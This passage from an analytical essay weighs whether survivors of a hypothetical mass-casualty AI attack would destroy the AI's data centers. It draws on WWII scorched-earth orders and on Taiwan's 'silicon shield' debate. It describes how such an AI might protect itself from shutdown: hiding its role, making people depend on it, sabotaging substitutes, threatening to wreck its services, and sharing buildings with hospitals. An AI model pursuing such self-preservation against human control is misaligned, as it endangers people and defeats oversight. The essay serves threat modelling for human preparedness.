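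The break-even rule shows how much this expectation matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two officials who depend on the same grid agree that a strike would remove four-fifths of the danger but that losing the grid would kill 10% of survivors. The one who thinks the AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone can accept the loss of up to about 88% of survivors, and should strike. The other, who puts the chance at 5%, can accept the loss of only about 4%, and should refuse.

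After a mass-casualty attack, most survivors would probably be more like the first official. The Germans had some evidence that life under American occupation was bearable, because towns further west had already surrendered and their residents were still alive. Survivors of an AI attack would have just watched the AI kill a large part of humanity. The AI might still persuade some of them by keeping hospitals supplied in places that cooperated, or by making a convincing case that it had got what it wanted. Persuading them would be easier if, like Sable, it had hidden its role in the attack.

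The AI would benefit most from persuading the people who had to carry out the order. For an air strike, these might be a few crews who lived far from the target, as the team at the Dnieper dam did. Disobedience would be much more effective if the government sent local staff to shut down hundreds of sites by hand instead of bombing them. An official like Speer could then report that the sites were out of action while leaving some running, and a government with damaged communications might not find out for weeks.

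Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially when they differ in many other ways. The Soviet Union had thousands of miles of land to retreat into and expected to fight on, while Germany had almost nothing left to defend. Other invaded countries might have behaved differently from both.

Both governments were also trying to keep useful infrastructure from an advancing army. Nobody at Zaporizhzhia thought the turbines themselves were dangerous, and an engineer in the Ruhr who spared a power station in April 1945 did little to change the outcome of the war. A data center running a hostile AI would be part of the enemy as well as something the enemy could use. Engineers who spared it would leave the AI able to act, so they would need much more confidence in the AI's intentions than the Germans needed in the intentions of the Americans.

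As the Soviets did with their factories, survivors could save hospital and bank records before striking the sites that held them, by copying the records to machines the AI did not control. They could not move a national grid. The Soviets needed the weeks they gained at the Dnieper to move one steelworks, but copying records would take less time if hospitals and banks had prepared for it.

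## Taiwan's chip factories as protection against attack

The Soviet and German governments ordered people to destroy infrastructure after an enemy had invaded. Many people in Taiwan hope that the world's dependence on their chip factories will prevent an invasion. An AI that relied on people needing it too much to destroy it would be making a similar bet. Writers have argued about Taiwan's bet since 2000, and Taiwan's customers have had time to respond to it.

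### The silicon shield

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons without promising to fight for it. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, the journalist Craig Addison (2000) argued that the island's electronics industry would protect it anyway. He expected an attack to cut off much of the world's computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of American, Japanese and European companies. He thought the United States would very probably intervene for that reason, as it had in Kuwait, where he believed it acted more for oil than for democracy. He developed the argument in his book *Silicon Shield* (2001).

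By the end of that decade, Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to China. Addison explains on SemiWiki, a chip industry website, that his 2009 documentary therefore argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would hurt China too. Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction," according to the Taipei Times (2009).

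Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used Addison's phrase in a 2021 Foreign Affairs article. She wrote that the chip industry helped Taiwan protect itself and others against authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. But chips were a small part of her argument. The Taipei Times (2021) quotes her warning that Taiwan's fall would overturn the security arrangements behind seven decades of peace in the region.

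Most of the shield now consists of one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the chips that Nvidia, Apple and others design. According to *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's chips but has 90–92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that run AI models. A 2024 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave a lower estimate of Taiwan's share of this advanced capacity, 69% in 2022, with the rest in South Korea.

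Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, a tenth of its annual output. China's economy would shrink by almost 17% in the first year and the American economy by almost 7%.

TSMC has been inconsistent about whether its factories protect Taiwan. In 2022 its chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave the factories "non-operable" and that China's need for them was a deterrent (Taipei Times, 2022). A year later he said that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one (Taipei Times, 2023).

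China's restraint so far doesn't prove that the chip factories deter an invasion. China also did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC's founding in 1987, and it has other reasons to hesitate, including the sea crossing and the US Navy.

### The Broken Nest proposal

In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

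Jared McKinney and Peter Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. If Taiwan and its partners could no longer count on defeating an invasion, they could try to make Taiwan not worth conquering. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020, so losing TSMC would cripple China's high-tech industries during the war and for years afterward.

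The article also recommends preparing Taiwan for guerrilla resistance, planning sanctions, and encouraging China's neighbors to rearm. The United States would restate that it does not support Taiwanese independence, to make waiting more tolerable for China.

McKinney and Harris cite as a precedent Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded. Germany never invaded, but Sweden also sold it the ore for most of the war, so the Germans had little to gain by seizing the mines.

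The hard part is convincing China that Taiwan would really destroy its chip factories. Once the island had fallen, destroying its best industry would only make its people poorer, so the threat has the same weakness as a promise to punish an AI after an attack. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed.

Governments could in principle arrange for data centers to shut down automatically after a mass-casualty attack. This threat would be more credible to an AI than a promise by officials who might back down. But a false alarm could kill people, and the system might act before anyone knew whether an AI was responsible.

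### Objections to the threat

Taiwan's officials have said publicly that they would not destroy the island's chip plants. In October 2022, after reports of an American plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy its plants, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau denied that such plans were being made, according to Taiwan News. Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war* reports that he saw no need to destroy the industry because the plants could not keep running without foreign equipment and parts.

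In May 2023, US congressman Seth Moulton suggested telling China that the United States would "blow up TSMC" if it invaded Taiwan. According to Taiwan News, Taiwan's defense minister replied that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility.

This is some of the better evidence for the dependence argument, because a government that might be conquered will not even threaten to wreck the industry it depends on. But officials who want investors to stay would probably rule this out whatever they had planned. The Taiwanese also expect to survive a Chinese conquest, like the German managers who saved their factories in 1945, while survivors of an AI attack might not expect to live if the AI won.

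Other objections concern the harm to Taiwan. McKinney and Harris admit it would be great, though less than that of a war between the United States and China. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC would also deprive Taiwan's forces of chips for their missiles, and that refusing to sell China chips would work better. Like isolating a data center, an embargo denies an adversary the use of a facility without destroying it.

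McKinney, Harris and Chan (2022) debated the article in *Broken Nest*, a podcast, and disagreed about how much the threat to destroy the plants would add to deterrence. Eric Chan, a US Air Force strategist, pointed out that TSMC's headquarters is about seven miles from a likely landing area, so a war would probably wreck the plants anyway. Harris answered that a guaranteed loss would deter China more than a possible one.

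In *Broken Nest*, the podcast's second part, Roger Cliff (2022) mostly agreed with Chan on this point. China sells more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, and a war would probably end that trade. Losing chips as well would add relatively little to that loss.

A small additional loss can deter an invasion only if the decision is already close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 and expect losses of 60 from a war. If losing the chips adds another 10, they still gain by invading. If they already expect losses of 95, the same 10 raises the total to 105, which is enough to deter them.

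China's leaders may not make this kind of calculation. Chan argued that Chinese leader Xi Jinping had accepted serious economic damage to bring Hong Kong and China's technology companies under control, and would accept more for Taiwan. Cliff considers the value of unification almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders cannot work out how much damage China would accept for it. Harris replied that, according to US intelligence officials quoted in The New York Times, Xi does worry about access to Taiwan's chips.

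An AI would have the same difficulty estimating how much hardship survivors would accept. The survivors would be trying to stay alive, which is a stronger motive than national prestige.

### How customers reduce their dependence

During the chip shortage of 2021, American companies had about five days' supply in stock, according to ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*. Governments took this as a warning and began paying for factories elsewhere.

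In 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona. By 2025 it had promised to invest $165 billion in the United States. It raised the figure to $265 billion in July 2026 and to $365 billion that December, when it described plans for 12 manufacturing and packaging facilities in Arizona, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion*. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports that so far one Arizona plant is in volume production and that TSMC expects a second to follow from the third quarter of 2027.

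The US government has used tariffs to speed this up. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted American factories to make half the chips the country needed. He asked how the United States could get the chips it would need to protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95% of them. Addison argued that this dependence would bring the Americans to Taiwan's defense, but by Lutnick's reasoning it could leave them unable to come. Taiwan's chief negotiator rejected an even split.

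The United States and Taiwan signed an investment memorandum in January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. Taiwan got a 15% tariff rate and preferential treatment for its chips, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026). By late November, the United States had not announced its separate tariffs on chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for TSMC's July increase in U.S. investment.

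After the July announcement, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology, which is the hardest to replace, on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The Boston Consulting Group report forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall from 69% in 2022 to 47% in 2032, while the American share would rise from zero to 28%. TSMC has since promised to invest much more in the United States, so Taiwan's share may fall further. But even with hundreds of billions of dollars, customers would need many years to replace Taiwan's advanced factories.

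They can adapt faster by changing what they buy. During the 2021 shortage, Tesla switched to other chips and rewrote its cars' software for them within weeks. The Chinese company Huawei stockpiled chips before American restrictions cut it off from TSMC in September 2020. Three years later it was selling a phone with a fairly advanced chip from a Chinese manufacturer, though TSMC's chips were better.

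Restrictions like these also weaken the shield, because China has less to lose from an invasion if it can't buy the chips in peacetime. An article in the Taipei Times (2022) warned that cutting China off entirely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading." An AI could make the same mistake by cutting off a disobedient country's medicine or electricity, which would leave that country with less reason than any other to spare the data centers.

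Being indispensable can also cause resentment. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues that protecting chip factories is no reason for Americans to fight China, and that TSMC's American investment may come to look like a bribe. A Taipei Times opinion article, *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025), complains that the idea of a silicon shield makes the Taiwanese seem to be holding the world hostage. An AI that had killed millions could expect a much angrier reaction than Taiwan, a friendly democracy that sells people chips they want.

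### An AI that counted on being needed

Survivors who depended on an AI would have good reason to look for substitutes, and the AI would be less protected from attack as they found them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the AI's services would at first kill 10% of survivors, that a strike on it saves lives on balance if it kills fewer than 2%, and that new substitutes halve the death toll every six months. A strike would then save lives on balance after about 14 months.

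How long the protection lasted would depend on what people had to replace. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace an AI model with others, while a chip factory takes years to build. An AI that needed only three years, as Sable does, might be safe for long enough if people had to build new factories to replace it, but it would be in more danger if they could manage with older software and more staff.

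The AI might respond by sabotaging the substitutes, but survivors who noticed would have another reason to strike. It might also attack again while it was still protected. That strengthens Gruetzemacher's case for preparing substitutes in advance. Survivors who had not done so would be safer building them without the AI knowing.

Addison's original argument suggests that dependence could also protect an AI by giving a government reason to defend the AI's data centers against a strike by another government, as he expected the United States to defend Taiwan. This would help the AI even if most survivors wanted to destroy it. But the United States no longer promises to fight even for Taiwan, a friendly democracy. Going to war to protect a mass killer would be much harder to justify at home or abroad.

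An AI could also copy the Broken Nest proposal and threaten to ruin the services it ran if survivors moved against it. The threat would do little to deter a government ready to bomb the data centers, since it would already have accepted losing whatever ran there. It would do more to deter survivors who hoped to isolate or capture the sites and keep the services.

### Trusting a provider that has attacked its users

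TSMC's customers worry that China will interrupt their supply, but they don't expect TSMC to harm them, and Taiwan has attacked nobody. The AI would be offering its services to people whose families it had just killed. The survivors would have good reason to doubt that the services would continue or were safe to use.

Both doubts strengthen the case for a strike under the break-even rule. Suppose losing a service would kill 10% of survivors, but they see a 50% chance that the AI will soon withdraw it anyway. A strike then raises the expected deaths by only about 5% of survivors.

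Suppose survivors also think the AI could use the service to attack them again, and that this raises its chance of killing everyone from 20% to 30% if they don't strike. If a strike would leave a 10% chance either way, the break-even share rises from about 11% to 22%. Distrust would then have both halved the loss from a strike and doubled the loss survivors could accept.

People sometimes keep buying from a supplier they have come to fear. Russia provided about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, the year before it invaded Ukraine, and still provided about 19% in 2024. European governments kept buying some of the gas while they looked for other sources, and Russia itself had cut off several customers. But Russia was not trying to kill its customers, and European governments would surely have tried to stop buying sooner if the gas might have been poisoned.

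Survivors might still accept services they could check. They could test a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to everyone, though this would miss harm that took years to appear. Software that controls a water plant is harder to check, because it could work properly for months and then fail at a time the AI chose. If the AI had hidden its part in the attack, survivors would have no particular reason to check.

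Survivors who distrusted the AI would still need electricity and ordinary hospital software as much as before. An AI known to be guilty of the attack might therefore be better protected by sharing a grid and buildings with a hospital than by treating the hospital's patients.
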